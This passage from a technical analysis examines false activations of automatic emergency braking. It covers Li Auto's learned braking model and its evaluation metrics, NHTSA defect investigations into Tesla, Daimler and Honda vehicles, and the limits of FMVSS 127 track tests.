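The last step is needed because 20% of the human-labelled windows require braking, while almost none do in ordinary driving. A teacher trained on so many emergencies begins to predict danger on empty roads, and the student learns the same error. Without the safeguards in steps 1 and 4, the teacher's output contradicted the TTC check in 0.22 of every 1,000 windows, or about 22,000 windows in a pool of 100 million. With both safeguards, the number of contradictions fell to about 1,000.

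But the TTC check catches only absurd errors. In the earlier example, the car was 1.6 seconds from the overhead sign when the system commanded braking, so a braking label there would pass. The model also receives a list of tracked objects instead of camera images. If the radar has put a ghost object on that list, this training includes no information showing that the road is clear.

### Two scores on recorded scenes

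Li Auto tested the models on 2,000 accident scenarios and 6,000 safe ones chosen because they might provoke false braking. Each scenario lasted 15 seconds. The models received a safety score on the accident scenarios and a comfort score on the safe ones, both averages out of 100.

An accident scenario scores 100 if the car avoids the collision. Otherwise the score is the percentage of speed that the car loses before impact:

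*100 × (v₀ − v_c) / v₀*

Here *v₀* is the speed when the system first commands braking and *v_c* the speed at impact. A safe scenario scores 100 if the system does nothing. If it brakes, the score is the percentage of speed that the car keeps, where *v_min* is the lowest speed it reaches:

*100 × v_min / v₀*

The models that used unlabelled data all had the same 100 million windows.

| Method | Safety score | Comfort score |
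|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 47.51 | 96.23 |
| Supervised: human labels only | 47.90 | 92.70 |
| Self-training: a model learns from its own labels | 58.77 | 89.23 |
| Noisy Student, a variant of self-training | 62.39 | 85.73 |
| Teacher and student without the safeguards | 62.43 | 81.72 |
| Final method | 67.80 | 97.67 |

Three of the learned models improved safety by braking more when they didn't need to. Without the safeguards, the teacher and student raised the safety score by almost 15 points over the supervised model, but the average speed lost in harmless scenes rose from 7.3% to 18.3%. An engineer who tested only on accidents would have seen the safety gain and missed the unnecessary braking.

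The final method beats every other method on both safety and comfort. Changing another method's threshold could not have matched this, because braking more readily could raise its safety score but would further lower its comfort score, which was already behind. Each safeguard removed most of the needless braking on its own. Dropping the doubtful labels raised the comfort score from 81.72 to 95.85, and discarding the labels that failed the time-to-collision (TTC) check raised it from the same starting point to 96.38.

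The comfort score does not count false activations. The final method's average loss of 2.33% could come from 140 full stops in the 6,000 scenarios, or from about 1,400 activations that each cut the car's speed by a tenth. The rules lost 3.77%, equivalent to 226 full stops, so the learned system might brake falsely more often than the rules, but more gently. The score also favours fast roads because it measures speed lost as a percentage. A car that slows from 120 to 90 km/h on a motorway scores 75, while one that slows from 20 to 10 km/h in a car park scores 50, even though the motorway slowdown is much worse for the driver behind.

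The safety comparison may be biased against the rule-based AEB. If the 2,000 accidents came from Li Auto's own cars with that system running, they include only crashes it failed to prevent. The new system could fail in some emergencies that the old one handled well, and this test would not detect those failures.

### What a ratio of 100 to 1 leaves out

Li Auto then trained a version on a billion windows and ran it silently for 10 million kilometres. After reviewing every brake command twice, the company reports more than 100 justified activations for each false one, which means a precision above 99%. Li Auto does not give the number of activations, so readers cannot calculate the rate of false activations per kilometre. The same ratio could result from one false activation in 10 million kilometres or from a hundred.

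| | Justified | False | Ratio | False per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 150 | 1 | 150:1 | 0.1 |
| Trial B | 15,000 | 100 | 150:1 | 10 |

Both trials would support Li Auto's statement, but drivers in Trial B experience a hundred times as many false activations. The Poisson method puts Trial A's rate below 0.47 per million kilometres at 95% confidence. Trial B's rate is more than twenty times the limit of one per 2.3 million kilometres described earlier.

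Data from other fleets suggest that Li Auto's silent trial was closer to Trial A. The Cadillacs, trucks and Hondas in the previous section had between 51 and 116 automatic braking events per million kilometres. At those rates, Li Auto's trial would have produced roughly 500 to 1,200 brake commands, of which at most 11 could be false. A false-alarm rate of at most about one per million kilometres would be a good result. But this estimate assumes that Li Auto's system brakes about as often as those in other cars on other roads. Li Auto could remove the need for that assumption by publishing two whole numbers.

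The ratio also depends on what counts as justified. For Company A's trucks in the previous section, it was 233 to 1 under the narrow definition of false braking (no valid object in the lane) and less than 1 to 2 under the broad one. *Learning to Annotate Delayed and False AEB Events* (Hao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Li Auto's labelling scheme, which defines a false trigger as braking "with no threat". That sounds closer to the narrow definition, under which much nuisance braking would count as justified.

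The company also seems to define success broadly in its publicity. Pandaily's *Li Auto Surpasses 1.5 Million Cumulative Deliveries* reports that AEB has avoided 2.61 million collisions, 20,000 of them severe. That is about 1.7 for every car sold. At the American rear-end crash rate, a car driven 15,000 kilometres a year would have one such crash about every 150 years, so drivers would surely have avoided most of the 2.61 million collisions without AEB.

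Labelling errors matter more as the ratio of true to false activations rises. Hao and colleagues at Li Auto estimate that about 1% of the events their reviewers labelled true were really false or delayed (the system braked too late). In a trial with 10,000 activations labelled true and 100 labelled false, that 1% would be 100 events. If all of them were false, the ratio would drop from 100:1 to about 50:1. The second check in the silent trial may have caught most such errors, but Li Auto does not report how often the two checks disagreed.

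### A billion kilometres with the brakes on

After the silent trial, Li Auto sent the system to hundreds of thousands of cars over the air and enabled braking. In six months, the cars drove more than a billion kilometres. The distance between accidents was 35% longer than with the rule-based system alone, which means 26% fewer accidents per kilometre.

Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large over such a distance. A bigger concern is that the two groups may have differed in other ways. Li Auto does not say whether the rule-based cars drove in the same months and regions or with the same sensors. If Li Auto compared the same cars before and after the update, a change of season, more experienced drivers or other software improvements could account for part of the 35%.

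Li Auto does not define "accident", and the 26% fall is large enough that the definition matters. AEB cannot prevent a scrape in a car park or a hit from the side. If it could act in half of all recorded accidents, the new system would have to prevent about half of those, on top of what the rules already prevented, to reduce the total by 26%. That is possible if Li Auto counted only certain kinds of accident.

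Over-the-air updates make a fair comparison easy. Li Auto could have sent the update to a random half of the cars and to the rest three months later. With 100,000 cars in each half and the American rear-end crash rate, the cars without the update would have had about 160 rear-end crashes in those three months. If the update reduced crashes by 26%, the updated cars would have had about 120, a difference that chance would seldom produce.

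The accident count comes from drivers' reports and from impact sensors in the car body. A light bump may not trigger a sensor, and a driver who feels at fault may not report it. If the count misses the same share of accidents in both groups of cars, the 35% figure is unaffected. But the count would still miss some harm from false braking. For example, if the car behind swerves into a barrier without touching the Li Auto, the Li Auto's sensors register no impact, and its driver may not know about the crash.

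An accident total also can't show how many accidents the system caused. If the rule-based cars have 100 accidents over some distance, a new system would leave 74 whether it prevented 26 and caused none or prevented 36 and caused 10. Yicai Global reported a crash of the kind a system can cause. A Li Auto L9 Pro braked abruptly on a motorway in Hubei because its driver-assistance system mistook a lorry pictured on a billboard for a real one, and the car behind ran into it. The police held the L9's owner fully responsible. The driver-assistance system, rather than the learned AEB, triggered the braking, but an accident total would count such a crash the same as any other.

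Li Auto publishes no false-activation figure for the billion live kilometres, although it has much of the data needed to calculate one. Hao and colleagues report that the company's servers collect thousands of recent AEB events at dawn each day, and a model labels each as true, false or delayed within an hour. Analysts then check fewer than 100 of them. In about 100,000 human-labelled events, there were 50 true activations for every false one and 50 for every delayed one. This does not contradict the silent trial's 100:1, because the collection may over-represent rare events and *Learning to Annotate Delayed and False AEB Events* describes the production AEB as rule-based.

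The labelling model can make human review manageable but cannot replace it. When it is set to find 90 of every 100 false activations, it also flags about 61 events that are not false. Like the braking model, it works from the list of tracked objects, so a convincing ghost object could cause errors in both. However, the labelling model also receives the frames after the braking, when a ghost may have vanished. To estimate the live false-activation rate, Li Auto would still need people to check a random sample of the events that the model labels as true.

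### Releasing braking in stages

A staged release limits the harm from problems that earlier tests missed. Each stage exposes more people than the last, so it should also provide evidence that the last one could not. Tesla had earlier planned to increase braking force in stages, starting with mild braking, for the same reason.

| Stage | Evidence it should add | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Replay and simulation | Which brake commands the new version adds or removes on complete drives | New false activations, or lost correct ones |
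| Silent driving | False activations per kilometre, by severity, on customers' roads | An upper bound above the limit |
| Live braking in a small group | Speed lost, drivers' reactions, and whether the silent rate holds | A live rate clearly above the silent one |
| Wider release in random order | Accidents compared with cars still waiting | More hits from behind, or more drivers switching AEB off |

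Li Auto mentions a staged rollout after the simulator, but it reports nothing between the 10 million kilometres driven in shadow mode and the billion driven with live braking. The live fleet, at about 5.5 million kilometres a day, would cover the shadow-mode distance in less than two days. A smaller group of cars may have taken months to drive that distance and met more varied weather.

Turning on braking in a small group of cars tests whether the false-activation rate from the silent trial holds in live use. If the silent trial had 10 false activations in 10 million kilometres, a thousand cars driving a combined 3 million kilometres with braking on should have about three. Nine would be a warning, since a live count that high would occur only about 2% of the time if the true rates were equal.

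Tesla found a software fault through a limited release in October 2021. According to Tesla's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the company sent new software to customers in its early-access programme for Full Self-Driving late on 23 October. The next morning, customers began to report false collision warnings and false AEB activations. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it, and on affected cars it disabled both functions or restored older software. Its engineers could reproduce the fault by that evening, and they began sending out a fix the following morning. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

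When the car woke from a low-power mode, two of its chips had lost contact with each other. The neural networks that process video then ran less consistently and miscalculated the velocities of other vehicles. Replaying road recordings on an office computer would probably have missed this fault, because the recordings don't capture the car waking up. Running the software silently in cars that customers park and restart might well have found it.

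The early-access group was also large enough to reveal the fault. Tesla received 39 possibly related reports from 11,728 cars over two days, or about one for every 300 cars. If it had started with 1% of the group, about 117 cars, it would have had a 68% chance of receiving no reports. A first stage that small needs automatic logging of every activation, because too few drivers complain.

Switching AEB off for a day adds little risk by comparison. At 15,000 kilometres a year, the 11,728 cars would drive about 480,000 kilometres in a day. At the American crash rate and the PARTS estimate of AEB's benefit, there would be about a 10% chance of one rear-end crash that AEB would have prevented.

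## Driver complaints and defect investigations

Tesla traced its October 2021 software fault within a day because customers complained almost as soon as the update reached their cars. Most false activations take longer to discover. An American driver whose car brakes for no reason can complain to the dealer, the carmaker or NHTSA. If enough drivers complain, the agency's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) may open a case, which can end in a recall.

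### From a complaint to a recall

A complaint shows that a driver felt the car brake and saw no reason for it. The driver may have missed a real hazard and usually can't tell which system braked. Similar complaints about one model are still a good reason to ask the carmaker for data, which NHTSA does in a preliminary evaluation. Carmakers also send the agency field reports under an early-warning scheme. These reports helped prompt one of the Honda cases below, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), one of the short summaries the agency publishes under that title whenever it opens, upgrades or closes a case.

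In an information request about Accords and CR-Vs, NHTSA (2022) asked Honda for every complaint, crash report, lawsuit and warranty claim that might relate to unneeded braking, with the date and mileage of each incident. It also asked how these cars differed from "peer vehicles", similar Honda models outside the investigation.

If the risk remains unclear, NHTSA can upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, in which investigators examine the vehicles, according to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem*. Adler's *NHTSA probes Freightliner Cascadia automatic emergency braking* reports that a preliminary evaluation rarely leads to a forced recall, but that manufacturers often recall vehicles during one.

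| Stage | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Owner complaints | Drivers of one model describe similar braking | Which system braked, and whether anything was there |
| The carmaker's answers | How many more reports the company has, and what the vehicles recorded | How many false activations nobody reported |
| Engineering analysis | What triggers the braking, and how hard the vehicle brakes | How often drivers meet that trigger |
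| Recall | The carmaker or NHTSA has decided that a safety defect exists | Whether the remedy works |
| Closure without a recall | NHTSA sees too little risk to continue | Whether a defect exists |

Data stored in the vehicle can fill some of these gaps. In *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), a letter to Daimler Truck, NHTSA asked for the stored braking event closest to each reported incident, including the speed before and after, the duration, the hardest braking commanded and the name of the system that commanded it. These records can show what the truck did, but not whether the road was clear.

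### The Tesla slowdowns

The largest of these cases by number of reports concerns the Tesla slowdowns described earlier, in which cruise control or a Level 2 system, not AEB, typically cut the car's speed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. NHTSA opened the case on 16 February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026. By then it covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. The agency had 1,182 complaints and Tesla had 25,731 reports, for a total of 25,900 without duplicates, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026).

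NHTSA identified no collisions. If every reported slowdown had the same chance of causing a crash, the absence of crashes in 25,900 reports would mean that chance was below about one in 8,600, at 95% confidence. The hypothetical AEB system described earlier caused one crash per 200 false activations, but it braked hard, whereas Tesla drivers usually cut the slowdown short with the accelerator. The bound also holds only if drivers who crashed would have reported the braking to Tesla or NHTSA, and not only to their insurer.

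NHTSA said some of what Tesla's data showed "aligned with" the company's move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. This is weak evidence that the move was the cause, because other software changed too. Many drivers did report shadows on sunny roads, which could confuse a camera but not a radar. A better test would compare cars from the same model year, with and without radar, on otherwise identical software.

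In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates aimed at the slowdowns. NHTSA had received 758 complaints by 4 May (NHTSA, 2022), and it received another 424 before it closed the case. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

NHTSA closed the case because the hazard was low. The cars stayed in their lanes, and the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. The agency added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect and that it could act again. Like a limit weighted by severity, the decision was based on how little harm the slowdowns did, so it is not evidence that they were rare.

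### Trucks that brake for a bridge

NHTSA opened the Daimler case, which concerns automatic emergency braking (AEB), in May 2023 after 18 complaints. The case covered an estimated 250,000 trucks from model years 2017 to 2022, and no crashes had been reported. Drivers described anything from a brief touch of the brakes to a complete stop in the travel lane (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2023). When the agency upgraded the case in October 2025, it had reports on 347 different trucks. Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025). NHTSA says these reports "may relate" to false braking, so it has not established that false braking caused the crashes.

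The summary's total of eight injuries is probably too low. All eight come from two incidents that drivers reported to NHTSA. The 11 injury incidents that Daimler reported are listed with zero injuries, and its fatal incident with zero deaths, presumably because nobody entered the numbers.

Daimler stated that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and reduce the truck's speed by 5 mph. This could be true even if false braking caused all 24 crashes, since a few long activations could account for them.

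Two triggers are known. One is a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, which made NHTSA's test truck brake hard. Daimler objected that the test did not represent real driving, but a steel plate also caused one of the ten false activations that comma.ai found in its customers' Hondas. The other trigger is an overpass on Interstate 71 near Louisville, Kentucky. Daimler Truck North America's *Detroit Assurance Kentucky Interstate 71 Road Hazard* (2025) warned truck owners that a feature of the southbound side could set off AEB. It advised them to avoid the overpass until the state fixed the problem or, if they could not, to keep to the far-right lane.

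Neither trigger is an official explanation of the 347 reports. In its letter of 27 April 2026, NHTSA was still asking Daimler about false radar targets, misaligned sensors and interference from other vehicles' radars. Daimler had until 8 June to answer and could be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation if it did not.

### Honda's two explanations

NHTSA opened its first Honda case in February 2022 with 278 complaints. The case covered 1,732,000 Accords and CR-Vs. Six drivers alleged a collision with minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022). By the time the agency upgraded the case and added newer cars, it had 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash. Including Honda's own reports, the total was 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. A separate case covers the Insight and the Passport, with 475 affected vehicles and three alleged crashes, according to NHTSA's *ODI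 Resume* (2025).

In both cases Honda suggested that some customers may not have understood the system and its limitations. Many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or called it normal. A dealer's failure to reproduce the braking is almost no evidence against the complaint, because if a car brakes falsely once every 10,000 kilometres, it has a 0.2% chance of doing so on a 20-kilometre test drive.

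Owners had also sued Honda in 2018, and in April 2026 a jury sided with the company. According to Carscoops, Honda maintained that the system was imperfect but not defective. In a statement published by the Miami Herald (2026), the company said that the allegations did not reflect the system's "common real-world performance". That statement could be true even if the system braked falsely once a year.

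Three months after the verdict, American Honda told dealers that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration in 2018–20 Accords and 2017–19 CR-Vs, and offered new software (*American Honda's Product Update (2026)*). A week later, it reissued the bulletin and explained instead that the update would "enhance driver experience", but the software's program numbers had not changed. The new wording also covers adaptive cruise control and a function that helps keep the car on the road, so some drivers who blamed AEB may have felt one of those instead. Honda called the campaign a product update, not a recall, and planned to start notifying owners in late August.

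### Reports per 100 vehicles

Dividing reports by the number of vehicles gives a rough comparison. The Accord and CR-V figures are from the opening of the case.

| Vehicles | What braked | Number of vehicles | All reports per 100 vehicles | Complaints to NHTSA per 100 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | Cruise control and Level 2 | 695,000 | 3.7 | 0.17 |
| Tesla early-access cars, 2021 | AEB, with false warnings | 11,728 | 0.33 | Not given |
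| Honda Insight and Passport | AEB | 295,125 | 0.16 | 0.036 |
| Daimler trucks | AEB | 250,000 | 0.14 | 0.013 |
| Honda Accord and CR-V | AEB | 1,732,000 | Not given | 0.016 |

Tesla's figure of 3.7 reports per 100 cars may count the same car many times, whereas the Daimler total and the one for the Insight and Passport count each vehicle once. NHTSA lists 3,547 distinct vehicle identification numbers in the Tesla case but doesn't explain which reports they cover. If all 25,900 reports came from those cars, they averaged about seven reports each, and only 0.5 of every 100 cars under investigation had any reports.

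None of these figures is a false-activation rate, because nobody recorded the distance driven. The 39 reports from Tesla's early-access cars came in over two days, while those in the other cases came in over years. If each Insight and Passport had covered 15,000 kilometres a year for three years, the total would be about 13 billion kilometres, and 475 reports would amount to 0.036 per million kilometres.

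Comma.ai found 6.0 false activations per million kilometres in the Hondas it examined. At that rate, the Insights and Passports would have had about 80,000 false activations, or roughly 170 for every vehicle with a report. This estimate is rough because the cars and their software may differ. But even if the true rate were ten times lower, about 94% of false activations would have gone unreported.

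The overlap between two sets of reports can be used to estimate how many events went unreported, as biologists estimate animal populations by catching and recatching animals. This method assumes that the two sets are independent. About 1,013 of NHTSA's 1,182 Tesla complaints duplicated reports that Tesla had. If drivers had reported independently to both, this would suggest that Tesla knew about 86% of all incidents. But NHTSA enclosed copies of its complaints with its letter to Tesla, so the overlap may exist only because Tesla received those copies.

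### Publicity spikes and fading interest

Complaints also rise when people hear that others have complained. NHTSA noted that complaints about the Tesla slowdowns coincided with the 2021 recall, the opening of the investigation and news coverage. The complaint ID numbers in NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) show a sharp increase. The agency appears to number complaints about all makes in a single sequence. The Tesla list includes six of the 500 numbers starting at 11449000 and 118 of the 500 starting at 11450000, or nearly one in four.

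A faulty software update could cause such a jump, but publicity better explains a second one. NHTSA counted 354 complaints when it opened the case, according to its *ODI Resume* (2022), though the closing summary gives 314 for the same day. By either count, the next dense cluster on the list starts soon afterwards. Of the 500 complaint numbers starting at 11452500, 108 are Tesla complaints.

Complaints about Daimler trucks did not surge in this way. NHTSA had 18 when it opened the case and 32 almost three years later. Truck drivers often don't own their vehicles and may complain to the fleet manager rather than to NHTSA, which would explain why Daimler had about ten times as many reports as the agency. A manufacturer whose customers read about cars online could therefore look much worse than one that sells to trucking companies, even if their systems brake falsely at the same rate.

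Fading interest reduces the number of complaints. Of the 50,000 complaint numbers starting at 11600000, only 21 are on the Tesla list. The software may have improved, but some owners had already complained, sold the car or got used to pressing the accelerator. Tesla could use telematics to separate these explanations by comparing the number of cruise-control slowdowns that drivers overrode per kilometre of cruise-control use before and after each update.

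Complaint rates are more useful for comparing similar vehicles with similar owners. Some of the Daimler trucks had an AEB system called OnGuard, and the others had one of three versions of Detroit Assurance. NHTSA found similar failure rates for the three versions, but a significantly lower claim rate for OnGuard on trucks of the same model and year. Under-reporting and publicity should affect both groups about equally, so the systems probably do differ. However, fleets with OnGuard may drive different routes, or OnGuard may also brake less often in real emergencies.

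### Whether complaints caught what testing missed

In the Tesla recall, driver complaints caught a fault that testing had missed. According to Tesla's amended report to NHTSA, the company decided on a recall three days after releasing the faulty software, and every affected car had a corrected version by 12 November 2021. The response was quick because the fault appeared suddenly in cars that had worked properly the day before, and their owners had volunteered to try new software.

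A fault present since the car was new is much harder to notice, because drivers have nothing to compare it with. Honda released its software update more than four years after the Accord and CR-V case opened. If each car drove 15,000 kilometres a year, together they would have driven over 100 billion kilometres in that time.

A test fleet could easily miss a trigger like the Kentucky overpass, since a truck has to drive that stretch of road in a particular direction and preferably in a particular lane. But NHTSA found the steel plate trigger with a single truck on a test track, so Daimler could have found it before the sale.

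It is unclear whether testing missed the Tesla slowdowns or engineers saw them before release and judged them acceptable. Drivers' complaints would look the same in either case, so an investigator needs the carmaker's test results and the limit it set on false positives. NHTSA has asked Daimler for both, including any required false-positive rate and the risk assessments behind it.

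## False-activation tests in vehicle regulations

Under the US standard that NHTSA issued in 2024, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, new cars will undergo two tests in which they must *not* brake. One is nearly the same as the track test in which a steel plate made a Daimler truck brake hard. The standard covers only vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg), so it does not apply to the Daimler trucks.

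Carmakers certify their own vehicles under the standard. NHTSA aims to buy the cars it checks on the open market, without telling the manufacturer.

### A steel plate and two parked cars

Road crews cover holes with steel plates, which some sensors have mistaken for obstacles. NHTSA chose the second test because city drivers often pass between cars parked on both sides.

| | Steel plate | Pass-through |
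|---|---|---|
| Layout | A plate 2.4 m wide, 3.7 m long and 25 mm thick lies flat in the middle of the car's path | Two dummy cars stand side by side with 4.5 m between their nearest front wheels, and the car drives between them |
| Speed | 80 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Light | Daylight | Daylight |
| End of the run | The car reaches the near edge of the plate, or stops before it | The whole car has passed the fronts of the dummies, or stops before that |

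(NHTSA's introduction to the rule also describes the plate as lying crossways, but the regulation itself puts the long side along the direction of travel.)

Both tests follow the same steps:

1. The car holds 80 km/h from five seconds, or 111 metres, before the plate or the dummies.
2. If the collision warning sounds, the test driver releases the accelerator within half a second.
3. In one version of the test, the driver never brakes. In the other, the driver brakes 1.1 seconds (24 metres) before the plate or dummies, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g, or about 4 metres per second squared.
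4. The car fails if automatic braking adds a peak of 0.25 g or more, about 2.5 metres per second squared, to the driver's own braking.

The version with driver braking checks that the system does not turn a light touch of the pedal at roadworks into an emergency stop.

If the simple AEB system described earlier registered the plate as an obstacle, it would start braking at 4 metres per second squared at a TTC of 1.6 seconds, 36 metres away, and would fail. A system that braked at 2.3 metres per second squared over the same distance would pass, although it would slow the car by about 15 km/h. A system could give a false collision warning on every run and still pass, because the limit covers only braking.

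The consumer organisation Consumer Reports wanted a limit of zero because passengers can feel braking at 0.25 g and it might distract the driver. NHTSA replied that weak braking is hard to distinguish from wind, tyre friction and engine drag, and is unlikely to cause a crash. That seems reasonable, since if the car lost 15 km/h by braking at 0.25 g, a driver following 15 metres behind would have about four and a half seconds before contact.

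The tests may also detect some phantom braking by cruise control. Under eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, testers may use any cruise-control setting, and the braking limit applies whichever function brakes the vehicle. A slowdown like those Tesla drivers reported would fail if the car lost 20 mph evenly over three seconds (3.0 metres per second squared), but would pass if it lost 10 mph over the same time.

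### What a few clean runs show

A few runs can show that engineers have fixed a known weakness. If an old version braked at the plate half the time, an unchanged system would have a 3% chance of completing five runs without braking. NHTSA gives a similar reason for the tests. It expects them to stop old faults from coming back in new technology.

These tests can't establish how often a car activates falsely on the road. Suppose a car brakes falsely at one steel plate in a hundred, and its owner drives over one every 1,000 kilometres. That amounts to 10 false activations per million kilometres from plates alone, more than the 6.0 from all causes that comma.ai found in its customers' Hondas. The car would still have a 95% chance of passing five test runs. Ruling out a fault this frequent with 95% confidence would take about 300 runs without false braking. Those runs would have to use different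 plates, because repeating the test with one plate in the same light would reveal little about how the car responds to others.

The test conditions also exclude many known triggers. The track must be dry and nearly level, with no rain or fog. The car must drive almost straight, and not towards or away from a low sun. No sign or bridge may be over the track, and apart from the dummy cars, nothing may stand within 7.4 metres of the car's path. These restrictions make the results repeatable, but they rule out the overhead sign at the top of a crest. Overhead structures were a common cause of false alerts in the field study of 150 trucks.

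ASC, a group of automotive suppliers, objected that a carmaker could program a vehicle to pass any specific false-activation test. It added that current sensors are less prone to the errors these two tests are designed to detect. Other industry groups said that two scenarios poorly predict false braking on real roads. NHTSA agreed that the tests are "by no means comprehensive", but argued that its inability to test every situation did not justify having no tests.

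NHTSA's argument holds as long as nobody treats a pass as evidence of a low false-activation rate. A car whose AEB never brakes would pass both tests. Carmakers can't exploit this because the same standard also requires the car to stop for vehicles and pedestrians.

### Curves and turns in the UN tests

The pass-through test resembles the "false reaction" tests in UN Regulation 152, for cars and light vans, and UN Regulation 131, for heavy vehicles. Regulation 152 also includes curved-road and turning scenarios. Porsche suggested that NHTSA use the UN tests. NHTSA agreed that curves and turns are relevant, but kept only its own two tests because regulation cannot cover every situation.

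That is a weak reason to leave out tests that already exist. Of the ten false activations in comma.ai's Hondas, six involved a vehicle ahead that was turning off the road, and only one involved a steel plate. Honda told NHTSA that AEB is likely to brake wrongly when the road bends left and a car is parked on the right. NHTSA answered that a well-equipped car can detect the shape of the road, which a curved-road test would check.

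Consumer ratings can set stricter crash-avoidance standards than regulation does and still not test for false alarms. In its comments on the US proposal, ASC noted that Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, had no false-activation test. NHTSA said that Euro NCAP did test AEB at speeds similar to those in FMVSS 127. Such a rating gives carmakers credit for early braking without deducting marks when their cars brake needlessly.

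### Documents and stored data

NHTSA considered two alternatives to the track tests. The first would have required carmakers to document that they had followed a recognised process, such as the ISO standards described earlier, to prevent false braking. Volkswagen and the supplier ZF supported this, and Volkswagen argued that development is the best time to deal with false positives. Mitsubishi replied that nobody can predict and document every false activation in advance. Fiat Chrysler said that a safety standard should set requirements for the finished vehicle, regardless of how the company developed it.

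NHTSA chose to test the finished vehicle. It still considered such documents useful, but said it could demand them when it questions a carmaker's certification or investigates a defect. It later did so in the Daimler case, after the trucks had been on the road for years. A rule requiring the documents could have prompted the same questions before the trucks were sold.

The second alternative would have made cars store data whenever AEB cut their speed by more than 20 km/h (12 mph). The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, supported the idea because investigators otherwise struggle to tell whether AEB was active. Volkswagen objected that judging an activation usually requires camera images, which most current cars can't store. Bosch, which makes these systems, said that recorder data can't show whether the system's decision was reasonable.

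The Cadillac study supports Volkswagen's objection, because four seconds of numerical data were not enough to tell how many activations were false. It also suggests that the 20 km/h threshold would have produced few enough records for an investigator to examine each one, since at most 20 events in 19.1 million kilometres slowed a car by that much. NHTSA left data storage out of the standard, but said it might consider it in a wider update of its rules on event recorders.

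Neither alternative would have required a carmaker to report false activations per kilometre. A regulator or buyer who wanted that figure would have to define a false activation on the road, as Transport for London's bus specifications do, and also set a limit and a minimum distance.

### Would avoiding contact cause more false braking?

The larger dispute over FMVSS 127 is about the tests in which the car must brake. A car approaching a stationary vehicle must avoid touching it at any speed up to 80 km/h if the driver does not brake, and up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes moderately. UN Regulation 152 requires this only up to about 40 km/h, and allows a collision at reduced speed in tests from 42 to 60 km/h. Carmakers asked NHTSA for a similar compromise, arguing that avoiding contact at higher speeds would force AEB to brake earlier, when the driver might still steer around the obstacle.

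The earlier formulas for braking and swerving show where the conflict begins. The table assumes an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared for both manoeuvres and a sideways movement of 2 metres for the swerve.

| Speed towards a stationary car | Latest full braking that avoids contact | Latest swerve that avoids contact |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 0.7 s before impact | 1.0 s before impact |
| 58 km/h | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
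| 80 km/h | 1.4 s | 1.0 s |

At 40 km/h, AEB can wait until the driver can no longer swerve and still stop the car in time. At 80 km/h, it has to brake 0.4 seconds before the last possible swerve. A driver who was about to pull out 1.2 seconds before impact would experience this as a false activation. But if AEB waited until 1.0 second before impact and the driver did nothing, the car would hit the obstacle at 42 km/h. These times are approximate. Brakes need a moment to build up force, so AEB would have to act even earlier, but the conflict is rarer than these times suggest because few drivers swerve so late.

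The conflict begins at lower speeds with pedestrians. In some tests, the dummy is a quarter of the car's width in from its edge, so a driver may need to move only 1 metre sideways. By the same formulas, braking has to begin before the last possible swerve at any speed above about 41 km/h, and the pedestrian tests go up to 65 km/h. Porsche warned that drivers who had seen the pedestrian and planned to steer around them would often regard the braking as false.

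The carmakers offered little data to show how often any of this would happen:

- **Ford** cited an internal study with randomly selected drivers in Germany, and said that AEB activations led to more rear-end collisions when the speed difference was above 60 km/h. It provided no data, and NHTSA could not find the study.
- **Honda** said that current systems would have to brake when they were much less certain of what was ahead.
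- **Bosch** reported from its own tests that, at about 75 km/h, combining data from several sensors in time to avoid the obstacle became hard to reproduce.
- **Volkswagen** argued that cars already protect people well in slower crashes, and found no serious injuries in 56 rear-end crashes at relative speeds below 50 km/h. With so few crashes, the true share with a serious injury could still be as high as 5%.

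NHTSA responded with track tests of production cars. In 2020, none of the 11 cars it tested passed every test with a vehicle ahead, though three avoided hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 72 km/h. In 2023, it tested six newer models, one of which, a Toyota Corolla Hybrid, avoided stationary and slower-moving vehicles at all the required speeds. In the hardest test, the Corolla was following 12 metres behind a car at 80 km/h when that car braked at 0.5 g. The Corolla avoided contact in two of five runs and hit the car at about 5 km/h or less in the other three.

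NHTSA concluded that carmakers could meet the requirement by the deadline because the Corolla came close without being designed for it. US law also lets the agency set standards that require better technology than any existing car has. But this standard requires a car to pass every run, and the Corolla failed three of the five hardest runs.

NHTSA also argued that a limited requirement would miss most deaths, since only about 1% of deaths in rear-end crashes occur on roads with speed limits of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less. It pointed out that steering clear of a crash requires an empty adjacent lane and a driver able to swerve safely at high speed. The standard also allows systems that release the brakes when the driver steers. In the example above, that would shorten the false activation to about 0.2 seconds but not prevent it.

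The carmakers assume today's sensors, while NHTSA expects better ones to offset the effect of braking earlier. The agency said it does not expect false activations from "well-designed systems". The Corolla's track results show that a car already on sale can brake early enough to avoid contact, but they don't measure how often it brakes falsely when owners drive it.

A carmaker could use shadow mode to run the earlier braking threshold silently in customers' cars, alongside the current one, and count the extra false activations per million kilometres. A high count would support the carmakers' case far better than Ford's unpublished study does, while a low count would leave them little reason to oppose the requirement on these grounds.

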